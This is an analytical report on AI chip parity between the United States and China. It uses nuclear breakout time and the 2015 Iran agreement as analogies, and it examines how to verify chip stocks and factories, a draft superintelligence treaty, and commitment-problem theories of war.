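The method uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If a phone maker gets fewer chips, it makes fewer phones, and its suppliers and customers lose business. Tracing these purchases shows how much of an economy depends on chips, including firms that never buy them directly. China probably scores high because it assembles so much of the world's electronics, often with imported chips.

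Such tables describe how industries buy in normal times. In a shortage, firms would find substitutes and save scarce chips for their most valuable products, so the method can overstate the damage, especially after the first year. The ratio of one country's damage to another's may be less distorted, unless one of them adapts much faster.

Bloomberg Economics reached a similar ranking when it included trade barriers and financial shocks as well as the loss of chips. It estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut first-year GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, Insurance Journal reports. China's loss would be about 1.7 times as large as the US loss, compared with 2.7 times in the other study, though the two studies measure different things. South Korea would lose 23% even though it has more chip factories than almost any other country, which suggests that domestic factories do little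 to protect an economy that depends on trade.

The opposing argument is that a war would favour whoever makes chips at home. China has been building a separate supply chain for years, while the American AI industry relies on Taiwan for most of its new accelerators. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten that industry's future. On this view, China could accept a deep recession if it expected to have the only growing stock of accelerators afterwards.

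Both arguments can be right, since a country can lose more GDP and still gain ground in AI. How much ground it gains depends on timing. If the stoppage began at the end of 2026 and lasted three years, the United States would still have almost four times China's stock when it ended, even with no new accelerators. After five years, China would have about one and a half times the American stock if Chinese output held at 15 million a year.

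## Nuclear breakout time and what carries over to chips

Political scientists say a country has *nuclear latency* if it could build nuclear weapons but has not done so. To judge how close such a country is to a bomb, governments usually estimate its breakout time, the time it would need to pass an agreed limit if it used everything it has. For uranium, the limit is enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, as Olli Heinonen, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines it for the Washington Institute. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the country has already enriched and how fast it can enrich more, so it combines a stock and a production capacity in one number.

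### The breakout formula

Uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. To reach that level, a country turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and spins it in thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes slightly. The physicist Robert Goldston, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that the effort, measured in separative work units (SWU), is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and the separating power of each.

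The IAEA treats about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. Heinonen puts the work needed to make that much from natural uranium at about 5,000 SWU. The breakout time is then roughly:

breakout time ≈ (work needed for one bomb − work already done in the stockpile) ÷ enrichment capacity per year

| Work already done in the stockpile | 2,500 SWU a year | 5,000 SWU a year | 10,000 SWU a year |
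|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2,500 SWU | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4,500 SWU | 2.4 months | 5 weeks | 18 days |

Halving the remaining work shortens breakout time as much as doubling the number of centrifuges. For a breakout time of exactly one year, the work in the stockpile and one year's capacity must add up to 5,000 SWU, so negotiators can allow more of one if they allow less of the other. Over a year, 1 SWU in the stockpile counts as much as 1 SWU of yearly capacity, but over a month it counts 12 times as much, because the centrifuges have only a twelfth of the time to work.

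Enriching uranium even slightly takes much of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, it is one in 25, so the centrifuges have removed more than 80% of the unwanted atoms. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that reaching reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. At 60% enrichment, the share is over 90%, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

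*Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, from the Washington Institute, gives an example of how much the starting material matters. Centrifuges with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a month if they started with enriched material. By the formula above, the same centrifuges would need ten months if they started with natural uranium.

### How the 2015 agreement used both limits

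In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, limits both parts of the formula. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%.

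The formula helps explain why negotiators chose those numbers. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, about 126,500 IR-1s would do 100,000 SWU of work a year, or 0.79 SWU each. The permitted 5,060 could therefore do about 4,000 SWU a year. The permitted stockpile contained about 200 kilograms of uranium, since the rest of the gas is fluorine. A bomb takes about 685 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium, so the stockpile held a little under a third of what Iran needed, which represented about 1,000 SWU of work already done. The remaining 4,000 SWU would take the permitted centrifuges about a year.

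Either limit alone would have been much weaker. Iran would have needed only about five months with 5,060 centrifuges and plenty of reactor-grade uranium, and just under seven months with the small stockpile and the 9,000 centrifuges it was running in October 2015.

The agreement also covered enrichment capacity that Iran was not using. Iran kept another 1,044 centrifuges at its underground Fordow site, but it could not use them to enrich uranium there for 15 years. If it had resumed enriching with them immediately, breakout time would have fallen from twelve months to ten. Iran had to store its other spare centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. It also accepted restrictions on building new ones, with surveillance of key centrifuge parts for 20 years. The agreement therefore limited the uranium, the centrifuges that enriched it and the production of more centrifuges. The closest equivalents for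 chips are accelerators, factories and factory equipment.

A one-year breakout time was only a rough measure of how close Iran was to a bomb. It left out the time needed to build the weapon itself, which US intelligence agencies expected to be about a year, though Iran could do this while it enriched the uranium. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, but US officials thought it was more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls breakout time a proxy for Iran's nuclear capabilities and quotes a State Department official who described it as a useful way to quantify negotiating goals.

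### What happened after 2018

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to its commitments for another year, then gradually abandoned them, stopping entirely in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In April 2021 it began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60%. That June the Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought Iran could conceivably make enough material for one weapon in a few months. In 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defence official, told Congress that the time needed had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days, as The Express Tribune reported. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

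Iran had exceeded both limits by then, but its stockpile made the bigger difference. In June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Goldston calculates that producing it had taken about 55,330 SWU, and that bringing all of it to weapons grade would take only another 564, or less than 60 per bomb. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have enriched enough for one bomb in about five days, so returning to the centrifuge limit without removing the uranium would have achieved almost nothing.

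Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. The IAEA has not been able to inspect the bombed sites since. The table compares the limits with the programme before and after the attacks:

| | Limit under the 2015 agreement | June 2025, before the attacks | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 enriching | over 20,000, many of them more powerful | unknown; known plants destroyed or badly damaged |
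| Enriched uranium | about 200 kg | 9,875 kg | unverified; probably still in Iran |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | no known enrichment since the attacks |
| Breakout time | at least a year | probably under a week | unknown |

The attacks destroyed much more of Iran's enrichment capacity than of its uranium stock. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), a memorandum that US officials read to journalists in June would require Iran at least to dilute it. By the formula, about 850 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could turn some of the 60% uranium into one bomb's worth in a month, if Iran could recover it and the machines ran perfectly. That is less than a twentieth of the number Iran had in 2025, and 850 centrifuges could fit in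 a much smaller site.

The IAEA cannot rule out such a site. The agency could not report the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, or how many centrifuges Iran had (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Inspectors still did not know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States threatened more attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

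Restoring the old limits would no longer restore the old breakout time, because Iran now knows how to run better centrifuges. State Department officials have said that this knowledge would have kept breakout time under a year even if the agreement had been restored. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* had warned that this might happen. *Coming Up Short* estimates that even a ban on all centrifuges and all enriched uranium might give a breakout time of only six or seven months, because Iran could install new machines quickly. That estimate assumes Iran has the machines in storage, which nobody outside the country can currently check.

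### The dispute over a fissile material treaty

The Iran agreement limited both stock and capacity in a country with no nuclear weapons. Countries that have nuclear weapons have never agreed on whether to limit both. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Two years later Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, found terms on which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could start negotiating. His terms mentioned only a ban on production, but left countries free to raise the question of existing stocks. Thirty years later the conference, which needs every member's consent, had still not produced a treaty.

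Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons since 2009. It argues that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stocks, and it wants the treaty to reduce existing stocks too. India, the United States, Russia, Britain and France want the treaty to cover only new production. All of them except India stopped making fissile material for weapons decades ago, so a production ban would change little for them. A UN group of experts from 25 countries considered several compromises in 2014 and 2015, but could not agree on how to treat existing stocks.

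A ban on making new accelerators would put China in Pakistan's position, because it would preserve the large American lead. China could reasonably ask for the existing stock to count, or for permission to build until it reached an agreed ratio. A limit on installed accelerators alone would let a country comply while building the factories to exceed it quickly.

### Whether latency gives a state influence

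If unused capacity gives a state influence, rivals have a reason to count it before it produces anything. Political scientists have tested whether nuclear capacity gives such influence, with mixed results. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presented a dataset of uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction plants covering 1939 to 2012. Its initial statistical analysis suggested that countries with such plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017), also a statistical study, found few of the benefits that nuclear weapons are supposed to bring, and some drawbacks, such as a risk of sanctions.

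This disagreement is hard to settle with statistics because only a few dozen countries have ever had the technology, and they did not acquire it at random. A country that expects to be attacked has more reason to build an enrichment plant, which could make latency look dangerous even if it helps. Rich countries with powerful allies can build one more easily, which could make latency look safer than it is.

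Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. It argues that nuclear latency helps a state win concessions when the state has enough technology to make a credible threat to build a bomb, but not so much that its promises to stop become hard to believe. More capacity can therefore reduce a state's influence. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) uses statistics and case studies and finds that latency can deter attacks and increase influence, but can also provoke arms races and conflict.

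Iran fits both accounts fairly well. In 2015 its enrichment programme helped it win relief from sanctions. Ten years later, with a breakout time of under a week, it could not deter an attack on that programme. One case can't show that the short breakout time caused the attack, but it is a reason to doubt that more latent capacity always makes a state safer.

These findings apply less clearly to chips. Much of the force of nuclear latency comes from the threat to cross a particular threshold by acquiring the bomb, and making more accelerators crosses no such threshold. A country's chip factories could still worry a rival enough to provoke export controls or, in an extreme case, an attack. The risk of provoking rivals therefore seems more likely to carry over to chips than the benefit of deterring them.

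### Testing the analogy

The 2015 agreement states that its provisions should not set a precedent for other countries. Applying its approach to chips would extend it to a different technology as well, and some parts of it carry over better than others.

The most serious problem with applying breakout time to chips is the lack of a threshold. Negotiators could calculate breakout time for Iran because about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for any country to make a bomb. No comparable number of accelerators makes a country dangerous. A treaty could set one, but the breakout time would then depend heavily on the number chosen. China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and Huawei is expected to make another 0.88 million in 2026. At that rate, and with few retirements, China would pass a limit of 3 million in 15 months and a limit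 of 5 million in three and a half years.

A suitable threshold for AI chips would also have to fall over time, whereas the work needed to enrich uranium is fixed by physics. Better algorithms let developers get the same results from fewer chips, so a limit that seemed safe one year could be too high the next.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile keeps its value until someone uses or dilutes it. Accelerators fail and become outdated, so over long periods production capacity matters more for chips than for uranium. Over short periods it matters less, because a new accelerator takes eight months to a year to start work, and the formula for chips has to include that delay.

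A country needs a full bomb's worth of uranium to make a weapon, but it can do a great deal of work with half the accelerators it wants. Owners use accelerators from the first day, and AI developers use them to help build the next generation of models, so a large stock can shorten the remaining steps as well as reduce their number. Enriching uranium has a partly similar effect, because each stage takes less work than the one before. Engineers can calculate that saving in advance, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much current AI speeds up the development of later models.

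The parties' starting positions also differ. Iran had no bomb in 2015, and the agreement aimed to keep it a year away from one. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and if there is a dangerous level of computing power, it may already be above that level. The Iran agreement was also deliberately unequal, since five of the six countries on the other side had nuclear weapons and accepted no limits on them. An agreement between the United States and China would have to bind both, which makes the fissile material dispute a closer precedent in this respect.

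Civilian use complicates limits on both enrichment and chip production. Fuel for Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr would take about 100,000 SWU a year, 25 times what the agreement allowed. The same capacity could produce enough uranium for about 25 bombs a year. Iran could accept the lower limit partly because Russia supplied the fuel. The problem is larger for advanced logic fabs, since most of their wafers go into products other than AI chips. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would do less harm to ordinary electronics, but it would not cover accelerators made without it, such as Huawei's 950PR.

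Chip production is easier to control than nuclear technology in that it depends on fewer suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each type of dual-use product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges despite decades of restrictions. No company outside the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines, so an agreement on chips could limit new capacity several years before it produced anything. This would work less well against existing capacity, or against Chinese fabs that make 7-nanometre chips with older machines.

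An agreement can remove centrifuges or close chip production lines, but the engineers still remember how to build and run them. This is the part of the Iranian experience that carries over most directly to chips. If CXMT learned to make high-bandwidth memory at a 70% yield and then had to stop, it could restart much faster than it first started. A limit on capacity would therefore give less warning the second time, even if both sides returned to the same number of machines.

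### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, before a planned summit between the American and Chinese presidents, applies breakout time to AI. It would pause development at a point where a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. It defines these as fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

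The target of two or three years includes a margin for error. The proposal is meant to keep the true breakout time to at least one year, so that governments can detect a violation and respond. If the estimate were three times too long, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months. If AI advanced faster than expected, the authority in charge could lower the limit, even if that meant ordering developers to destroy existing models.

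The proposal also lets negotiators trade one limit against another, as the uranium formula does. Allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of accelerators might give the same breakout time as allowing only Anthropic's older Fable 5 with twice as many. This approach is useful because it treats permitted models as a kind of stock and accelerators as the means of adding to it. The factor of two is only an illustration. Both sides could check the arithmetic for uranium, but their experts could defend very different estimates for AI. A government would have every reason to prefer the estimate that let it keep its best models.

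The target may also be hard to reach. The author thinks developers are only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, and that models anyone can download are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Destroying every private model would then add at most six to eight months, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Breakout would therefore take 18 to 32 months at the present pace, and only the upper part of that range meets even the two-year minimum. Any further delay would have to come from limits on accelerators and research, and the proposal leaves the design of chip controls to others.

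An adjustable limit also has a political drawback. Iran knew in 2015 exactly how many centrifuges it could run for the next ten years. Under this proposal, a country could follow every rule and still have to destroy its best model because someone abroad had published a better algorithm. Governments and companies might not accept such an open-ended obligation, and those that did would have a reason to hide their progress.

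The author attributes the collapse of the Iran agreement mainly to politics rather than to its breakout target. This is partly right, since the IAEA found Iran in compliance until after the United States had left. But a year of warning was useful only if governments could agree on how to respond. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in July 2019, its breakout time fell to weeks or less, and no response restored the original year. A longer breakout time for AI would likewise give governments more time to act without giving them more reason to agree on a response.

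The proposal also measures how far everyone is from danger, not whether countries are evenly matched. The United States and China could both be three years from the threshold even if one had seven times as many accelerators as the other. The country with fewer might still fear falling behind if the pause ended, and would have reason to keep building factories during the pause.

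## Monitoring chip stocks and chip factories

A limit on AI chips or factories is of little use unless rival governments can verify it. To verify a country's installed stock, inspectors would have to account for chips that one person can carry and that are spread across thousands of owners. Factories are easier to find because they are few, huge and hard to move. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that only two or three plants could run the TSMC process used for most AI chips of the time. But finding a factory doesn't show how many AI chips it could make, because that depends on its yield and product mix, which companies guard as trade secrets.

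### Checking a country's accelerators

Inspectors would normally start from a register in which each country lists its accelerators by site, model and serial number. The detail makes a false declaration easier to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of Russian missiles. If Russia declared only its total, another country would have to find most of the missiles to prove the figure wrong, but a visit to one base could be enough if Russia declared the number at each base.

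Inspectors don't need to see every accelerator. If a share *f* of the listed ones are missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the listed accelerators are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. A sample from the owner's register can reveal listed accelerators that have gone missing, but not ones that the owner left out. A sample from the manufacturer's shipping records can reveal both. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest checking random samples of chips in this way from manufacture to destruction.

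Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the response times limit how far it can be from each server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Older chips would also need new firmware, which their owners could refuse to install.

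Satellites can detect the buildings that house AI chips but not the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the features that make a data centre detectable. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers that are rare on buildings so small. A data centre a tenth that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the difference in cooling equipment makes the result plausible.

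Electricity records can also help locate data centres, because they draw power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would have to visit to tell them apart. Power is also a rough guide to computing capacity. A supply of 100 megawatts would run about 90,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, but fewer than 50,000 at the ratio for Huawei's Horinger campus.

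### Checking a factory

Output is much easier to verify than capacity. Inspectors could count finished accelerators as they leave the packaging plant, without learning the yield. Baker describes a Cold War precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors outside some of each other's missile plants. The monitors checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but did not enter the plants. Accelerators are far smaller, so chip inspectors would have to check parcels and bags as well as lorries.

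Monitors would also need to know which chips are accelerators. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chip manufacturers see much of their customers' designs, and that independent analysts can take finished chips apart. Scher and colleagues think large amounts of HBM and specialised arithmetic units make current AI chips easy to recognise, but a test based on HBM alone would miss Huawei's 950PR.

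To measure capacity, inspectors would have to know what machines a factory has, how fast they work, what share of the chips they make are usable, and which lines could switch to AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracing critical chipmaking tools and keeping a registry of production volumes and sales. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes surveillance for new factories, and the use of satellite images and electricity data to confirm that closed ones stay closed.

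Even a perfect list of machines would leave chip output very uncertain. If CXMT raised its HBM yield to SK hynix's level, for example, its output could more than double without any new machines for inspectors to find.

| Tool | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declared stock | Leaves out whatever the owner hides |
| Data-centre inspection | Stock at known sites | Needs access |
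| Satellite images | Location and size of large data centres and fabs | Unreliable for data centres below 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | Computing power in use, roughly | Misses idle chips; depends on the model |
| Location checks in chips | Whether a declared chip is where it should be | Older chips need new firmware |
| Counts at packaging plants | Output | Small objects are easy to miss |
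| Wafer and HBM records | The most accelerators a plant could have made | Depends on yield |
| Machine records | Capacity, including idle lines | Yield and product mix can change |

### Balancing the accounts

Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium a plant should have with the uranium they find there, a method called material balance accounting. The equivalent for accelerators is:

opening stock + output + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

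Inspectors should count chips separately for each model before converting to H100-equivalents. Otherwise, a country could replace powerful accelerators with weak ones without changing the total number of chips.

Suppose a country starts the year with 1 million accelerators of one model. It declares that it made 400,000, imported 100,000, exported 50,000 and scrapped 50,000. It should have 1.4 million, and inspectors find exactly that many in its data centres.

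They then look at the packaging plant's records, which show that it used 4 million HBM stacks during the year. Each accelerator takes eight, so the plant must have started 500,000 packages. With a 98% yield, it finished 490,000.

| | Declared | Using the factory's HBM records |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output | + 400,000 | + 490,000 |
| Imports | + 100,000 | + 100,000 |
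| Exports | − 50,000 | − 50,000 |
| Retirements | − 50,000 | − 50,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,400,000 | 1,490,000 |

About 90,000 accelerators are missing from the declaration. The country could explain this by claiming that only 80% of the packages worked, but mature packaging lines normally achieve 95–99%, which would still leave at least 75,000 accelerators unaccounted for. Inspectors could also ask to see the 100,000 failed packages, which is a good reason to require plants to keep their scrap.

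Counting logic wafers would have been a poorer check. If the wafers held 1.35 million dies, each accelerator needed two, and inspectors knew only that 60–75% of the dies worked, they would expect between 405,000 and 506,000 packages. Both the declared and true figures fall within that range.

### Chips made before monitoring began

Suppose the same country had another 300,000 accelerators in storage before the first inspection and never declared them. They are missing from both the opening and the closing stock, so the accounts balance every year. Inspectors cannot find them in factory records from the monitored period either. If 9% failed each year, about 187,000 would still work after five years.

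Inspectors would have to work out from old sales records how many chips existed when monitoring began. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied how much can be learned from public information, think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location, and chips can change hands after the first sale. The number of smuggled accelerators in China alone is estimated at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

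Rapid growth makes the chip stock easier to monitor in one way, because most of the stock is new and its sales records are recent. But any delay lets the unmonitored stock grow quickly. If the world adds 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the stock made without monitoring will be more than two and a half times as large at the end of the year as at the start.

Factories have a smaller version of the same problem. An inspector arriving in China now would have to establish how much of the stockpiled foreign HBM and chipmaking tools was left. If a plant had a hidden store of HBM, it could make more accelerators than inspectors would estimate from its future HBM deliveries. They could still detect the difference by counting finished accelerators at the packaging plant.

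### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published their draft treaty in November 2025. It is meant to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, not to keep countries equal in AI strength. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed.

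The draft sets the limit for existing chips at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have to move any larger group of accelerators into declared facilities and register them within 120 days, with serial numbers where available. They would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken accelerators would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a country could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

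An appendix sets out a slower timetable for finding them, starting with the largest sites:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Target for registration | Time to reach the banned training size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two years in the last row conflict with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, but they look more realistic because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Most accelerators are in large data centres, so inspectors could register most of the stock early.

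Inspectors would monitor new chips from the production of their logic and HBM until the chips were installed in a declared facility. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, could also cap annual production at a level that allowed replacements and modest growth. The stated purpose of the cap is to prevent countries from accumulating enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout.

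The draft agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about AI chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but the council would have to approve each equipment sale unanimously. Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement.

The treaty's inspectors would also need access to Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

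Much of the remaining inspection work concerns how the chips are used. Inspectors would watch declared data centres continuously, and owners would have to switch off accelerators whose use nobody could verify. An agreement on parity could leave most of this out, since inspectors would need to know how many accelerators each country has but not what they are computing.

### What is feasible now

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and judged that tracking new chips is technically feasible today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because so few companies make the essential parts. They also think a secret fab for leading AI chips is not currently feasible. Hidden chip stocks are the main weakness in verification. Investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them, but they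 could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Other studies largely agree about which monitoring methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most of the more technical methods need years of development. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider staff interviews and whistleblower protection the quickest to set up. They warn that existing chips "would be a challenge" for any system that tracks custody. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that location checks and other controls built into chips would take two to five years to secure against a state that wants to cheat but fears getting caught.

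This agreement is less reassuring because the studies build on one another. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, take their model of a sufficient system from Scher and colleagues. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. These problems may be harder than the technical ones. For example, chip companies would have to show foreign inspectors records that would be valuable to their competitors.

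The case for monitoring factories also relies heavily on TSMC and the three large HBM makers, but China has a separate supply chain. Outsiders still disagree about whether China makes HBM in volume. Inspectors with access to CXMT's production lines could probably find out in a few visits, whereas inspecting known data centres would never show how many smuggled chips are elsewhere.

Nuclear inspections have a similar record. Baker found that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The agency later investigated hidden facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. Secret AI chips would be harder to find in one respect, because enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while chips leave nothing comparable.

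### How far off each count could be

Inspection would improve all three counts, but by different amounts. The figures with inspectors are rough judgements based on the examples above.

| Count | Likely error without inspectors | Likely error with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | Nearly twofold for China (1.5–2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025) | About 1% for declared chips; unknown for hidden ones |
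| Yearly output | About 7% for Nvidia; much larger for Huawei | 1–2% if inspectors count finished accelerators |
| Production capacity | More than twofold for SMIC's advanced wafers | Small for mature factories; twofold or more where yields are still rising |

The error from missing a stockpile slowly shrinks as the chips fail, but the error from missing a production line grows every year. At 90,000 accelerators a year, the factory in the example would have produced more than the hidden stockpile of 300,000 within four years, even if none of the stockpiled chips failed.

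How much error is acceptable depends on the agreement. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft treaty's banned training size in under three hours, so missing one could defeat the treaty. The same cluster would be less than 1% of the American stock at the end of 2025 and about 5% of China's, which an agreement on parity might tolerate. Such an agreement would be less likely to tolerate a million hidden H100-equivalents, which would be about 7% of the American stock but more than half of China's.

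## Whether production capacity should count toward parity

An agreement that ignores chip factories can look fair when two countries sign it but become lopsided two years later. Capacity therefore deserves some weight if it could change the balance before the other side could respond. That weight depends on the rule for combining chips and factories into one measure. A century ago, diplomats argued over whether to count unfinished battleships, and then over whether to count industry in general.

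### Why a fair bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of its answers is the commitment problem, which arises because no higher authority can hold a rising state to today's terms once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack early because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded.

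German leaders in 1914, for example, feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down if, from one period to the next:

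growth in what the rising state could win by force > what both sides save by not fighting

Suppose two states share a prize that yields the same benefit every year, and both value each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's. If one year's benefit is worth 1, the whole prize is worth 20 today. A war would destroy a fifth of that, or 4, leaving 16 for the winner. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning today, so it would get 6.4 on average from a war. If its chance jumps to 70% next year, it would get 11.2 on average from a war then, or about 10.6 at today's value. This increase of 4.2 is more than the 4 a war would destroy, so the declining state attacks now, even if its rival offers it the entire first year's benefit.

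If the same rise takes three years, at ten percentage points a year, the gain in any one year is at most 1.2 and a peaceful bargain exists. Both cases end at the same balance and differ only in speed.

These models describe war, but a chip agreement would more likely end with one side withdrawing or cutting off supplies. Withdrawing does a state much less harm than fighting, so a smaller shift could be enough to break the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

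In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why states that expect a shift in power don't bargain over the shift itself. In his basic model, they can trade the resources that decide who would win, and war never happens, however large or fast the expected change. Fearon had also mentioned that a rising state might limit its own new strength to avoid an attack. A country with many chip factories could do this by closing some, or by accepting fewer installed accelerators in return for keeping them. Neither trade is possible if the agreement gives factories no value.

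### When latent capacity is a sudden shift

Latent capacity meets Powell's condition when it is large compared with the rival's strength and can produce accelerators quickly. Making accelerators from stored dies and memory takes a month or two. Switching production lines takes most of a year to get accelerators into use, converting memory lines takes 16 to 20 months, and new fabs take three to five years to reach full output. A rival that wanted to respond with its own accelerators would face similar delays.

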